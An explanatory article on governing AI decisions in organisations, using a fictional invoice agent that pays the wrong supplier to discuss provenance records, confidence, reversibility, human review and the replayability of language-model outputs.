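# Provenance, confidence, reversibility and reviewability of AI decisions in organisations

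## What are the four properties, and why ask for them decision by decision?

Organisations use AI systems to pay invoices, screen job applicants, match identities, settle insurance claims and change live software. Each of these is an automated decision, meaning an outcome or action that an AI system produces or substantially shapes, whether or not a person signs it off. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include a recruiter's choice among five candidates after software has cut the list from five hundred, because the software largely shaped that choice.

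Four properties of an AI decision matter to whoever has to answer for it. Provenance is the documented chain from the decision back to the data, model, instructions, settings and people that produced it. Confidence is how sure one can reasonably be that the decision is right, given the estimated probability that it is right and how well supported that estimate is in the particular case. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the decision's effects or compensate for them and, if so, who can, by when and at what cost. Reviewability is whether a person with the authority to change the decision can understand it, find its errors and correct them.

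### One wrong payment

A fictional wholesaler in the United States uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software tools, to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each emailed invoice, matches it to a record in the supplier file and pays the bank account on that record. One morning Northgate Millwork Inc. sends a bill for $18,400. The supplier file also holds Northgate Millwork Services LLC, an unrelated repair firm that the wholesaler used once, two years ago. The agent matches the bill to the repair firm's record and pays that firm instead. Nobody notices until day nine, when Northgate Millwork Inc. asks where its money is.

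The system is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Its input, called the prompt, contains standing instructions, the details of this invoice and retrieved documents, which here are the few supplier records that a search step ranked closest to the name on the bill. The model's output includes a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, such as an instruction to pay $18,400 to a given supplier number. Before the payment program acts on the request, the system compares a match score with a threshold of 0.90. The score measures how alike the invoice and the supplier record are on the system's own scale. Here it was 0.93, so the system let the payment proceed. Because the sum exceeded $10,000, it also went to a human approver, who saw a supplier name, an amount and a green tick, and approved it.

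Products on sale come close to this, but they tend not to make the payment themselves. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices. It matches suppliers by official registration number, by similar name and address, or by an AI search of past transactions, then prepares drafts that a person must approve. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, has gone further. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, its agent assembled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of live use, but a person or a separate system still had to release the money.

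The Northgate payment may have gone out because the model misread the name, the search step missed the right record, someone in accounts merged two records last spring, or the provider (the company that supplies the agent to the wholesaler, its deployer) switched to a new model over the weekend. Each cause needs a different fix, but the bank statement looks the same in every case. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, treats provenance as the way to find out how a system arrived at an action. Provenance there includes the retrieval query, the prompt, the identity of the model, the tool calls and the human approvals. An ordinary log would show only that a payment left at a certain time under the agent's account. TechTarget calls that an audit trail and distinguishes it from a decision trail, which also preserves the available evidence, what the AI did with it and what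 the reviewer saw.

The 0.93 measures resemblance, which is separate from how likely the match was to be right. Two companies with nearly the same name resemble each other whichever of them sent the bill. Correct paperwork does not prove that an invoice is genuine either. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags* describes fraudulent invoices that carry the correct purchase order number, familiar items and a plausible amount, and come from a hijacked email account. Honest errors also get through. Trustmi (2026), a payment-security company with a product to sell, examined a year of one global firm's records and found 59 probable duplicate invoices that the firm had paid twice. Eight in ten of those had passed through the standard process of matching the invoice to a purchase order.

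*How AI is changing the fight against invoice fraud* gives a limit of 48 hours to cancel an ACH payment, a common kind of US bank transfer, and five days to start a reversal. Its author, Kim, is finance chief at Ottimate, a company in the same business. By day nine both periods have run out, and the wholesaler has to ask the repair firm to return the money.

One person did look, but had hardly any chance of catching the error because the screen showed only a name, an amount and a tick. A careful clerk would have had a fair chance if the screen had shown the tax number on the invoice beside the one in the supplier file. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) points out that a record can contain an approval without showing what the approver checked.

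### Why average accuracy does not settle any of this

Developers usually describe an AI system by the share of cases it gets right. If the agent matches 99% of invoices correctly and handles 5,000 a month, the wholesaler can expect about 50 wrong payments a month, but cannot tell from that figure which they are or what caused them. The chance of a correct match is presumably lower than 99% for the Northgate invoice, since a supplier with a near-twin in the file is much harder to match. The accuracy figure also counts a $40 stationery bill the same as an $18,400 one, and does not show what the approver could see.

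Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same complaint about agents in general, and one of their measures illustrates it. The measure is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. Suppose two agents are both right 80% of the time. Agent A gets the same four-fifths of the invoices right on every run and the rest wrong on every run, so *p* is always 1 or 0 and the score is 1. Agent B gets each invoice right on four runs out of five, so *p* is always 0.8 and the score is 0.36. The wholesaler can hope to find out which sort of invoice Agent A gets wrong and send that sort to a person. This wouldn't work with Agent B, which is equally likely to get any invoice wrong.

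Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and a simulated airline service desk. Over that period, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. Recent models stated confidence levels closer to their real success rates and broke fewer rules. But on the assistant tasks, models became no better at telling their own successes from their failures, and on the service desk, wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, are a narrow base for conclusions about agents in general.

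Even a perfectly accurate model would need its provenance checked, because a model can choose the right action and cite records that don't justify it. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) gave a language model five invented company decisions, three times each, along with policy records from a search. Some of the records were deliberate traps, such as drafts, expired waivers and exceptions meant for other situations. The model chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that had no authority over the decision. Checking outcomes alone would have missed these errors. The test was very small and Salas wrote the cases, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in companies.

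### Where the ideas come from

All four concerns predate current AI systems. Provenance comes from work on tracing data to its origins. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has a common model for provenance called PROV. It describes any trace as a set of things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or programs responsible. Confidence comes from forecasting, where people assign a probability to a single event and check it afterwards. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and Rabanser's team applies the same score to AI agents.

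The idea of reversibility comes mostly from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or are all undone. If the third step fails, the system rolls back the first two. The wholesaler's own ledger can work this way, but the bank transfer can't because it changes somebody else's books.

Reviewability comes from administrative law, under which courts examine the decisions of public bodies. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from the English version. With a few exceptions, an English judge reviews how an official made a decision, not whether the result was right. The judge checks whether the official did four things: weighed everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, did not hand the whole decision to someone else, and avoided even the appearance of bias. Officials have no general legal duty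 to give reasons. Judges cannot observe an official's thinking directly, which is roughly the difficulty people have with a large model, but courts have still found plenty to examine.

### The reviewability framework

Cobbe and colleagues borrow that method for both public and private organisations, but leave out the public-sector standards that go with it. They divide an automated decision process into four stages and twelve steps. The last column below shows one way the Northgate error could have begun at each stage of the wholesaler's process.

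| Stage | Steps | How the Northgate error could have begun here |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | The wholesaler wanted faster payments and never listed look-alike suppliers as a risk |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The provider tested on supplier files with no near-identical names |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | A manager guessed at 0.90 for the threshold, and the approval screen leaves out tax numbers |
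| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | An earlier misdirected payment came to light and nobody told the provider |

Their central claim is that this whole process must be open to review, not only the model. They argue that the model is one component among many and that the fault often lies elsewhere, in the purpose someone chose for the system, a bad assumption or the way people use the output. An account of the model alone can therefore be accurate and still miss the fault. They think much of the research on explaining models has this limitation, and that it also tends to leave the person affected by a decision to understand and challenge the machine. The table supports their claim, at least for an invented case. A flawless explanation of why the model preferred the repair firm would not address the threshold, the approval screen or the complaint that led to nothing. A reviewer can learn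 a lot without knowing how the model works, by examining the choice of training data, the information that went into this decision, the output and what a person did with it.

None of this requires recording everything. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a mass of undigested records can itself hide a problem. They want information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to whoever is likely to demand an account. They also insist that records cover what actually happened in use, because practice drifts away from written procedure. For example, a policy requiring approvers to check bank details is not evidence that anyone checked them.

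The framework is an argument from legal practice. It neither prescribes how to build a reviewable system nor tests one, and it concedes that transparency achieves little unless somebody has the power to act on it. It also fits an organisation that trains its own model somewhat better than a wholesaler that rents one. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) addresses that difficulty for connected devices, where one organisation's sensor feeds another's prediction service, whose output drives a third organisation's machine, and each organisation loses sight of the data once it passes to the next. The paper argues that even a coarse record of who passed what to whom would let an investigator work out where to look first. An invoice agent relies on a similar chain of an email host, a document reader, a model provider and a bank.

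Reviewability in this sense is very broad and includes most of what provenance covers. It is useful to separate the two for a single payment, because the payment can have a complete file but no reviewer with the time, knowledge and authority to find the error in it.

### A decision can have one property and lack another

In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that traded cryptocurrency, sent its entire holding of one token to a stranger who had asked for a donation of about $300. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the holding at $441,000, while DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* puts it at about $250,000 on paper. Outsiders can trace the decision very well. The stranger made the request in a public post, the blockchain records the transfer of some 52 million tokens, and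 the developer, Nik Pash, said that a session reset had wiped out the agent's memory of its own balance. Even if his account is correct in every detail, nobody can cancel the transfer.

Something like the reverse happened in November 2026, when Google banned the account of a software developer, Noah Dunnagan, with a message that a bot might have created it. TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* reports that Google staff spotted the error and restored the account, and that the company blamed a false alarm in an automated scanning system. Other users complain of bans with no real explanation and of largely automated appeals. The ban was therefore reversible, at least for someone whose complaint reached the right people, but the users affected could not trace the decision. Google evidently could, so the records existed but outsiders could not see them.

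In a plainer example, close to the wholesaler's business, Microsoft stores its invoice agent's prompts and responses for 20 days. A clerk who finds a badly coded draft on day 30 can still throw it away, but the prompts and responses that produced it are gone. At best, the clerk can consult the product's timeline of steps.

Confidence and reviewability can also occur separately. The wholesaler might have had an honest 70% estimate for the Northgate match but an approver who never saw it. Or the approver might have had the full file and ten minutes to read it, but no estimate. The properties still affect one another. Good records make review easier, and a five-day limit on reversals also gives the reviewer a deadline.

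No standard defines these four as a set, though laws and standards call for parts of them. Rabanser and colleagues use consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their predictability is close to confidence, but they have no dimension for provenance or human review. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* has seven requirements, nearly all about records and reviewers. None covers undoing a change after it has taken effect, or the chance that the change is right. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes "decision integrity rules" that cover sources, versions and reviewers and add a memory for overrides and near misses. The grouping into four is a convenience for people who design such systems, mainly because different people have to supply each part. At the wholesaler,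 engineers write the records, an analyst checks match scores against past payments, the treasurer knows the bank's deadlines, and a manager decides what the approver sees and how long the approver has to review it.

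## What must be recorded to trace a decision to its data, model, prompt and version?

On day nine the wholesaler knows only that $18,400 went to the wrong firm, and it has to work backwards from the bank transfer. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose records for this kind of search. They define decision provenance as exposing a whole "decision pipeline": the inputs to a decision, its nature and its effects. The idea builds on data provenance, or data lineage, which is the history of where a piece of data came from, where it went and how software processed it on the way. Scientists already keep such histories so that others can reproduce their results.

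Decision provenance covers choices people made while designing the system, such as the 0.90 threshold, as well as events on the day. It also includes tracing the later effects of a fault, because once the wholesaler finds the cause it will want to know which other payments were affected. Singh and colleagues add that the records can prevent errors, for instance if a system checks them and refuses data that has expired or came through an unreliable source. They argue for the idea but did not build or test a system.

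### The payment as a graph

PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's model, provides a standard form for such records. In PROV, files, prompts and payments are entities, a search is an activity, and whoever or whatever is responsible is an agent, so the human approver and the AI agent both count as agents. A few relations connect them: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and an activity *was associated with* an agent.

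The graph of the Northgate payment begins with the emailed PDF. Reading the PDF is an activity that used the file and generated a supplier name, an amount and a tax number. The search then used that name, and the graph continues in this way to the transfer.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entities it generated | Agent responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Emailed PDF | Supplier name, amount, tax number | Document-reading software |
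| Build the search index | Supplier file | Index | Provider of the invoice agent |
| Search for the supplier | Name, index | Three supplier records | Invoice agent |
| Fill the prompt template | Template, invoice details, three supplier records | Rendered prompt | Invoice agent |
| Call the model | Rendered prompt, tool definitions, model, settings | Response with a payment request | Invoice agent and model provider |
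| Apply the rules | Payment request, match score, thresholds | Referral to a person | Accounts manager, who set the rules |
| Approve | Approval screen | Approval | Approver |
| Pay | Payment request, approval, bank details | Bank transfer | Payment program |

PROV's relations point back in time, from a result to the activity that produced it and from that activity to its inputs. An investigator can follow them from the bank transfer to the PDF, the supplier file and the manager's rules, or in reverse from the index to every payment that relied on it.

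The system's design documents might contain a very similar diagram, but it would show how the process is meant to run. The wholesaler needs a record of what actually ran. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of record prospective provenance and the second retrospective provenance.

### What breaks when a link is missing

**Source data.** Besides the name and amount that the software extracted, the record needs the original invoice file and the version of the document reader. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the invoice was misprinted or misread. The record also needs a dated list of edits and merges in the supplier file, which would show whether last spring's merge touched either Northgate record. The supplier file as it stands on day nine might not show this, because someone may have corrected it since the merge.

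The search step reads a document index, a separate copy of the supplier file arranged for fast searching, which goes out of date between builds. The list of records the search returned shows whether the model had the right supplier to choose from. If it did not, the investigator needs the index as it stood that morning, or a version history good enough to rebuild it, to learn whether the supplier was absent or ranked too low. Repeating the search on day nine may give a different answer, because the system has rebuilt the index since.

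Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. A note from two years ago that "Northgate" means the repair firm would be an input to today's payment, even though it appears in no supplier record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing AI agents, recommends that each note carry its source, date, supporting evidence and later changes. None of the memory systems reviewed in the survey fully handled conflicts between stored notes.

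Tracing a decision to its prompt requires a record of both the rendered prompt and the template's version number. A prompt template is standing text with gaps for the details of each invoice. The rendered prompt is the full text that the model received after the software filled those gaps, including any supplier record that the software cut short to save space. The version number helps to find other payments with the same fault. If version 14 introduced a badly worded instruction, the wholesaler can list every invoice that version 14 handled.

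The record needs to include the model snapshot, the fixed version that produced the answer, because a product name can refer to different models on different days. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation, has separate fields for the requested model and the one that responded. In the examples in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613". Without the snapshot, a wholesaler whose provider switched models over a weekend could not sort its payments into those before and after the switch.

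**Sampling settings.** These settings control how the software chooses among the possible next pieces of text, to which the model has assigned probabilities. Temperature, for example, affects how often it picks a less likely one. Without these settings, an investigator can hardly tell whether the wrong match happened by chance or is an error the model would make every time, though identical settings may not produce identical output. The reason the model stopped is also worth recording, since an output that reached its length limit may be missing its last lines.

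**Tools.** The record should include the tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and what values, or arguments, it needs. A careless description can cause a sound model to make a wrong call. Wang and colleagues stress the need to record where each argument's value came from. A plain log may show that an agent read a web page and then sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page or from the user. For the wholesaler, the main concern is the bank account number, because a plain log doesn't show whether it came from the supplier file or a fraudulent invoice. The record should also include the tool's result, which shows whether the payment program carried out the model's call.

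The record should include the value, version and start date of each rule or threshold, and the name of whoever set it. For example, if a payment passed only because a manager had lowered the match threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 in October, a record containing only "passed" would not show the change.

The record of an approval should include the approver's name, the time, what the screen displayed, which attachments the approver opened, how long they spent and what they changed. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) attaches a fixed preview of the proposed action to each approval request, which at least preserves the information the approver was given. Software cannot observe what the approver was thinking, and Singh and colleagues note that such intentions need to be entered manually, for example in a box for the reason.

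### A complete record

Here is a full record for the fictional payment. The last column names the organisation that has each item first-hand, because the wholesaler can keep only what the others pass on.

| Item | Northgate payment, Monday 9 November 2026 | Who has it first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Pay invoice 7731, $18,400, to supplier S-2093 (Northgate Millwork Services LLC) | Wholesaler |
| Source document | PDF received by email at 09:12; original file and its hash | Wholesaler |
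| Extracted details | "Northgate Millwork Inc.", $18,400, tax number ending 417; document reader version 5.2 | Agent's provider |
| Supplier file | State at 09:14. S-1187 (Northgate Millwork Inc.): phone number edited by a named clerk on Friday at 16:40; status "awaiting check" | Wholesaler |
| Index | Build 311, Sunday 02:00; 4,212 of 4,213 suppliers; excludes status "awaiting check" | Agent's provider |
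| Search | Query "Northgate Millwork Inc."; limit of three results; returned S-2093, S-0871, S-1540 with their full text | Agent's provider |
| Agent's memory | None used | Agent's provider |
| Prompt | Template version 14; full rendered text and its hash | Agent's provider |
| Model | Requested "ledger-large"; answered by "ledger-large-2026-11-05", in use since Saturday; response ID | Model provider |
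| Settings | Temperature 0; limit of 800 tokens (pieces of text); no seed; stopped normally | Agent's provider |
| Response | Full text, including "name and trade match" and the payment request | Model provider |
| Tool call | Payment tool, definition version 3. Supplier number from the model; amount from the invoice; bank account from the supplier file | Agent's provider |
| Rules | Match score 0.93 from scorer version 2; threshold 0.90; approval needed above $10,000; rule set 9, set by the accounts manager on 3 March | Wholesaler |
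| Approval | Named approver; screen version 6 with name, amount and green tick; opened 09:58:10, approved 09:58:19; no attachment opened | Wholesaler |
| Result | Payment program accepted the request at 09:58:21; bank reference | Bank |
| Known gaps | Model's training data and any instructions added by the model provider: not disclosed | Model provider |
| Housekeeping | Record format version 2; date for deleting the full text | Wholesaler |

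The prompt listed three suppliers, and Northgate Millwork Inc. was not one of them. On Friday a clerk had updated the firm's phone number, which changed its record's status to "awaiting check", and Sunday's index build left out every record with that status. The model had also changed over the weekend, and an investigator who had only the model names would probably have blamed that change. The index build needs fixing, and the wholesaler should check every other invoice that the agent searched against build 311. The model may also be partly at fault, because it could have used the differing tax numbers to reject all three suppliers. The wholesaler would have to rerun the case with the previous model to find out whether it would have done so.

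Few people want to read all seventeen rows. Singh and colleagues expect that some users will only want to know which organisations were involved, while a regulator may need much more. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to serve different readers from the same records. The software turns an application's logs into a provenance trace, extracts the relevant facts and puts them into prepared sentences. The researchers avoided generative AI for the wording because it can produce false statements, and the explanations have to meet legal obligations. They tried the method on credit card applications and the allocation of school places. Development took as little as two hours per sentence, though this figure comes from two scenarios that the researchers designed with their partners.

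### PROV-AGENT and the questions it supports

Standard PROV has no special categories for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them, along with categories for AI agents, tool executions, models and responses. A programmer puts a one-line tag on each tool and sends model calls through a small wrapper, and the software copies their inputs and outputs into the provenance graph as the system runs.

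The group's example is a metal 3D printing system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors report on each printed layer, a physics simulation explores possible settings for the coming layers, and another program scores them. An AI agent using the model GPT-4o then picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one mistake can spread through a print with thousands of layers. The researchers work through five questions that a user can put to the graph:

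- What is the complete lineage of a decision, back to the first input data?
- At layer 2, what did the agent decide, which scored options did it have, and what was its reasoning?
- What prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
- How did one decision influence later steps?
- Where did erroneous data originate, and how far did it spread?

All five also apply to invoices, and the last leads from Northgate's missing record to the other payments at risk. The evaluation is a demonstration on a workflow that imitates the planned printing system. It shows that the graph can store the answers, but not how often a real trace would be incomplete. The first version records only an identifier and a name for each agent, although the design allows for recording the versions of the agent's models and tools.

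The tags contain only what somebody thought to include. Singh and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of disclosed provenance, their term for records that programmers write into an application. With observed provenance, the operating system or platform records data as it moves between programs. This misses less, but it produces far more material and covers only that platform. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need both.

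### What a graph cannot establish by itself

Even a complete graph contains links of different strength. Wang and colleagues classify links by how they are known. Software can directly record that the search returned S-2093 and that the prompt contained it. The claim that the missing supplier caused the wrong payment is an inference, and testing it means rerunning the case with the supplier restored. The model's phrase "name and trade match" is only a declaration, because a model can give reasons that did not drive its choice. The same graph therefore gives a weaker answer to PROV-AGENT's question about reasoning than to its question about lineage.

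A link also does not show that a record justified the decision it influenced. Someone has to read both to judge that, and more detailed logging does not help. Wang and colleagues advise a tool-using organisation to log each step rather than each token, and to put the effort saved into ways to rerun cases and people who can judge the evidence.

The survey covers 71 works and finds the field fragmented. Systems that check claims against sources mostly deal with retrieved documents and final answers. Systems that guard tool calls track data into the calls' arguments but often do not check whether the evidence supports the action. Few systems combine the two approaches. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory to the final action and any repair. The field also has no agreed measure of how complete a trace is.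 Such a measure is hard to devise because the missing parts were not recorded. The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations outwards, and nobody outside the team checked its ratings, so it may have missed some systems that do better.

### Common names for the fields

If software suppliers name their fields differently, the wholesaler cannot easily join the invoice agent's records to those of its other systems. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to standardise these names. They describe each model call as a span, a timed record of one operation. As of April 2026, they called for the name of the requested model where available, and recommended recording the model that answered, the temperature, the token count and the reason for stopping. The prompt, response, standing instructions and tool definitions were optional, and someone had to switch on their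 recording.

With the default fields, the wholesaler could therefore learn from the model-call record which model handled Northgate's invoice and how much text it processed, but not which three suppliers the prompt contained. OpenTelemetry's defaults leave out prompts and responses, which it warns are likely to contain personal data, and tool definitions, which can be large. The wholesaler also has to add its own fields for the supplier file's history, its threshold and the approver's screen, because the model-call fields don't cover them.

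OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the provider field, version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. Searching only for a new field name would miss older records, so each stored record should include the version of the conventions it follows. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they still had "Development" status after the move and that the repository had no official release by 21 August.

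### Full text, hashes and retention

An organisation can keep the full text of a prompt or only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text by a fixed formula. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces a 64-character code however long the text is, and changing a single comma changes the code completely. A reviewer can use the hash to check whether a given text is the original, but cannot recover the original from the hash.

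*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts safety analyses with language models. For each call, the tool logs the time, step, model, temperature, seed, text lengths, token counts, delay, any error, and hashes of the prompt and response. It keeps the full text only if the user asks for it. A second file for each run records the versions of the tool and its code, and hashes of the main input files. These hashes work well for someone who still has the files and wants to check whether they have changed.

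Storing only a hash of the rendered prompt would have worked badly for Northgate, because the wholesaler needs the text itself when a payment is disputed. With only the hash, the investigator would have to rebuild the prompt from the template, the invoice and the old supplier records, then check whether the hashes matched. A single stray space would make them differ, and the mismatch would not show where the difference was.

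Storage is unlikely to be a problem at 5,000 invoices a month. If each decision takes up 100 kilobytes of text, the records come to about 6 gigabytes a year, which costs very little to keep. Storage costs are more of a concern for a service that makes millions of decisions a day, or for a platform that records every movement of data. These systems can also use hashes to save space, by storing each template, tool definition and policy once under its hash and putting only the hash in the individual records.

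Privacy is a better reason to keep less. An invoice from a self-employed carpenter may contain a home address and bank details, and a full trace copies them into the prompt, the response and the tool call. Singh and colleagues point out that provenance records can themselves be sensitive and bring their own legal duties. Hashing short items does not solve this, because they can be guessed. A US tax number has nine digits, so a computer can quickly hash all billion possibilities and find the match.

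A reasonable compromise is to split the record. The wholesaler can keep the identifiers, versions, times, scores and hashes for years, and put the full text in a restricted store with an earlier deletion date. That date should allow enough time for errors to surface, within legal limits. A supplier on 30-day terms may not notice a missing payment for a month, which is longer than Microsoft keeps its invoice agent's prompts. If Northgate resends the original PDF after the stored text is deleted, the wholesaler can still use the hash to confirm that it is the file the agent processed.

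### Links that lie with the provider

More than half of the items in the sample record come from outside the wholesaler. The agent's provider runs the search and writes the prompt template, and the model provider knows what it trained the model on and whether it adds its own instructions. Even the provider's name in a trace can be wrong, because one company's interface may pass requests on to another company's model. OpenTelemetry therefore describes that field as the recording software's best knowledge.

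Before anything goes wrong, the wholesaler can store the response ID and exact time of every model call, so that the provider can find the call in its own records. In the contract, it can ask the provider to supply snapshot names, template versions and index build logs, to give notice of model changes, and to keep its records for as long as the wholesaler does. Singh and colleagues suggest contract terms of this kind. They also see mixed incentives for providers, since the records may expose a provider to liability or show that the fault lay elsewhere. If a provider refuses to supply a detail, the wholesaler should enter "not disclosed", so that nobody later takes an empty field to mean that there was nothing to record.

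## Can a recorded decision be replayed, and can the record be believed?

A replay runs a past decision again from its recorded inputs and settings. With the full record of the Northgate payment, for example, the wholesaler's engineer can send the stored prompt to the previous week's model and see whether it also picks the repair firm. A replay can help find a cause, but the answer may differ between runs even with the same inputs. Any error or gap in the record also carries over into the replay.

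### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each score by the temperature, taking the exponential and scaling the results to add up to 1. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.2. At 0 it always picks the token with the highest score, so it should produce the same text on every run.

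In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so their last digits depend on the order of addition. That order can vary on a shared server, which processes several customers' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chips split up the sums. So the wholesaler's prompt can get slightly different scores on a busy Monday morning than on a quiet Sunday.

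The difference usually has no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' grammar and translation, notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), short answers are less affected, and so are models whose token probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. An agent that outputs only a supplier number should therefore be easier to replay than one that writes a page of analysis first.

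Whoever runs the server can make a model's answers repeatable. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, reports that all 1,000 answers were identical when the company used calculation routines that give the same result whatever the batch size. A customer of a hosted model usually can't choose those routines. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval*, results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

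The model may also not have used the recorded settings. Some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted the setting, but it had no effect, according to company documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam. The wholesaler's record could therefore correctly list "temperature 0" as the requested setting even though the model ran at a different one.

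Over months, changes by the provider become the bigger obstacle to replaying a decision. Recording the snapshot's name shows a switch to a new model, but a fixed snapshot's outputs also depend on the software that runs it. In September 2025, Anthropic traced odd outputs from its Claude models to a fault in its sampling code that appeared only at certain batch sizes. Providers also retire old snapshots, and customers then can't rerun a case on the original model. An organisation that must replay decisions years later can avoid this by using a model it can download and storing it with the software that ran it.

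### How often outputs repeat

Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM tested whether models repeat their outputs on three financial tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of three US banks, turned plain-language questions into SQL database queries, and wrote short client messages in a fixed format. Five models did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. The researchers counted outputs as consistent only if the text was identical.

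| Model (billions of parameters, where known) | Bank reports, temperature 0 | Bank reports, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client messages, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 (8) | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 75% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 25% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

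The researchers went too far in concluding that large models are inherently inconsistent and that regulated financial work should use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study tested only one model of 120 billion parameters, on one provider's service, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how the provider ran the model. The Thinking Machines experiment, which the paper cites, made a model almost twice as large fully repeatable. Small models aren't always consistent either. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced distinct outputs in about 9% of runs at temperature 0, and GPT-4o mini did so in about 24%.

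Later results suggest that consistency depends on the prompt and the server as well as the model. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) repeated coding prompts 50 times at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 was perfectly consistent on the study's main set of prompts but produced six versions of the code for another prompt. All six scored the same on the study's measure, so the differences were superficial. A smaller model, RNJ-1, produced identical files for two prompts, and for a third prompt only the first run differed. A company that needs consistency has to test its own prompts on the service it will use, and repeat the test when either changes.

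### Repeating the decision

The wholesaler wants to know whether the agent would pay the same supplier again, and perhaps whether it would take the same steps to get there, but it rarely needs the same wording. An agent can often repeat a decision without repeating the steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) covers 2,957 runs on two invented tasks, handling suspicious transactions and handling faulty financial data, with 50 cases each. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every run for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%.

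In one of those cases, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but the agent called the tool for escalating the problem to a person only in the first. Anyone comparing only the final decisions would have missed that difference. Conversely, the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS made identical sequences of tool calls in three of the transaction cases but reached different decisions.

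These figures depend on how many times each case is run. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian ran hosted models three times per case and local ones eight times, so the hosted models had an easier test. Even so, a local Qwen model with 7 billion parameters ranked first on the transaction task, repeating its decision in all 50 cases, and tied for first on the data task with 94%.

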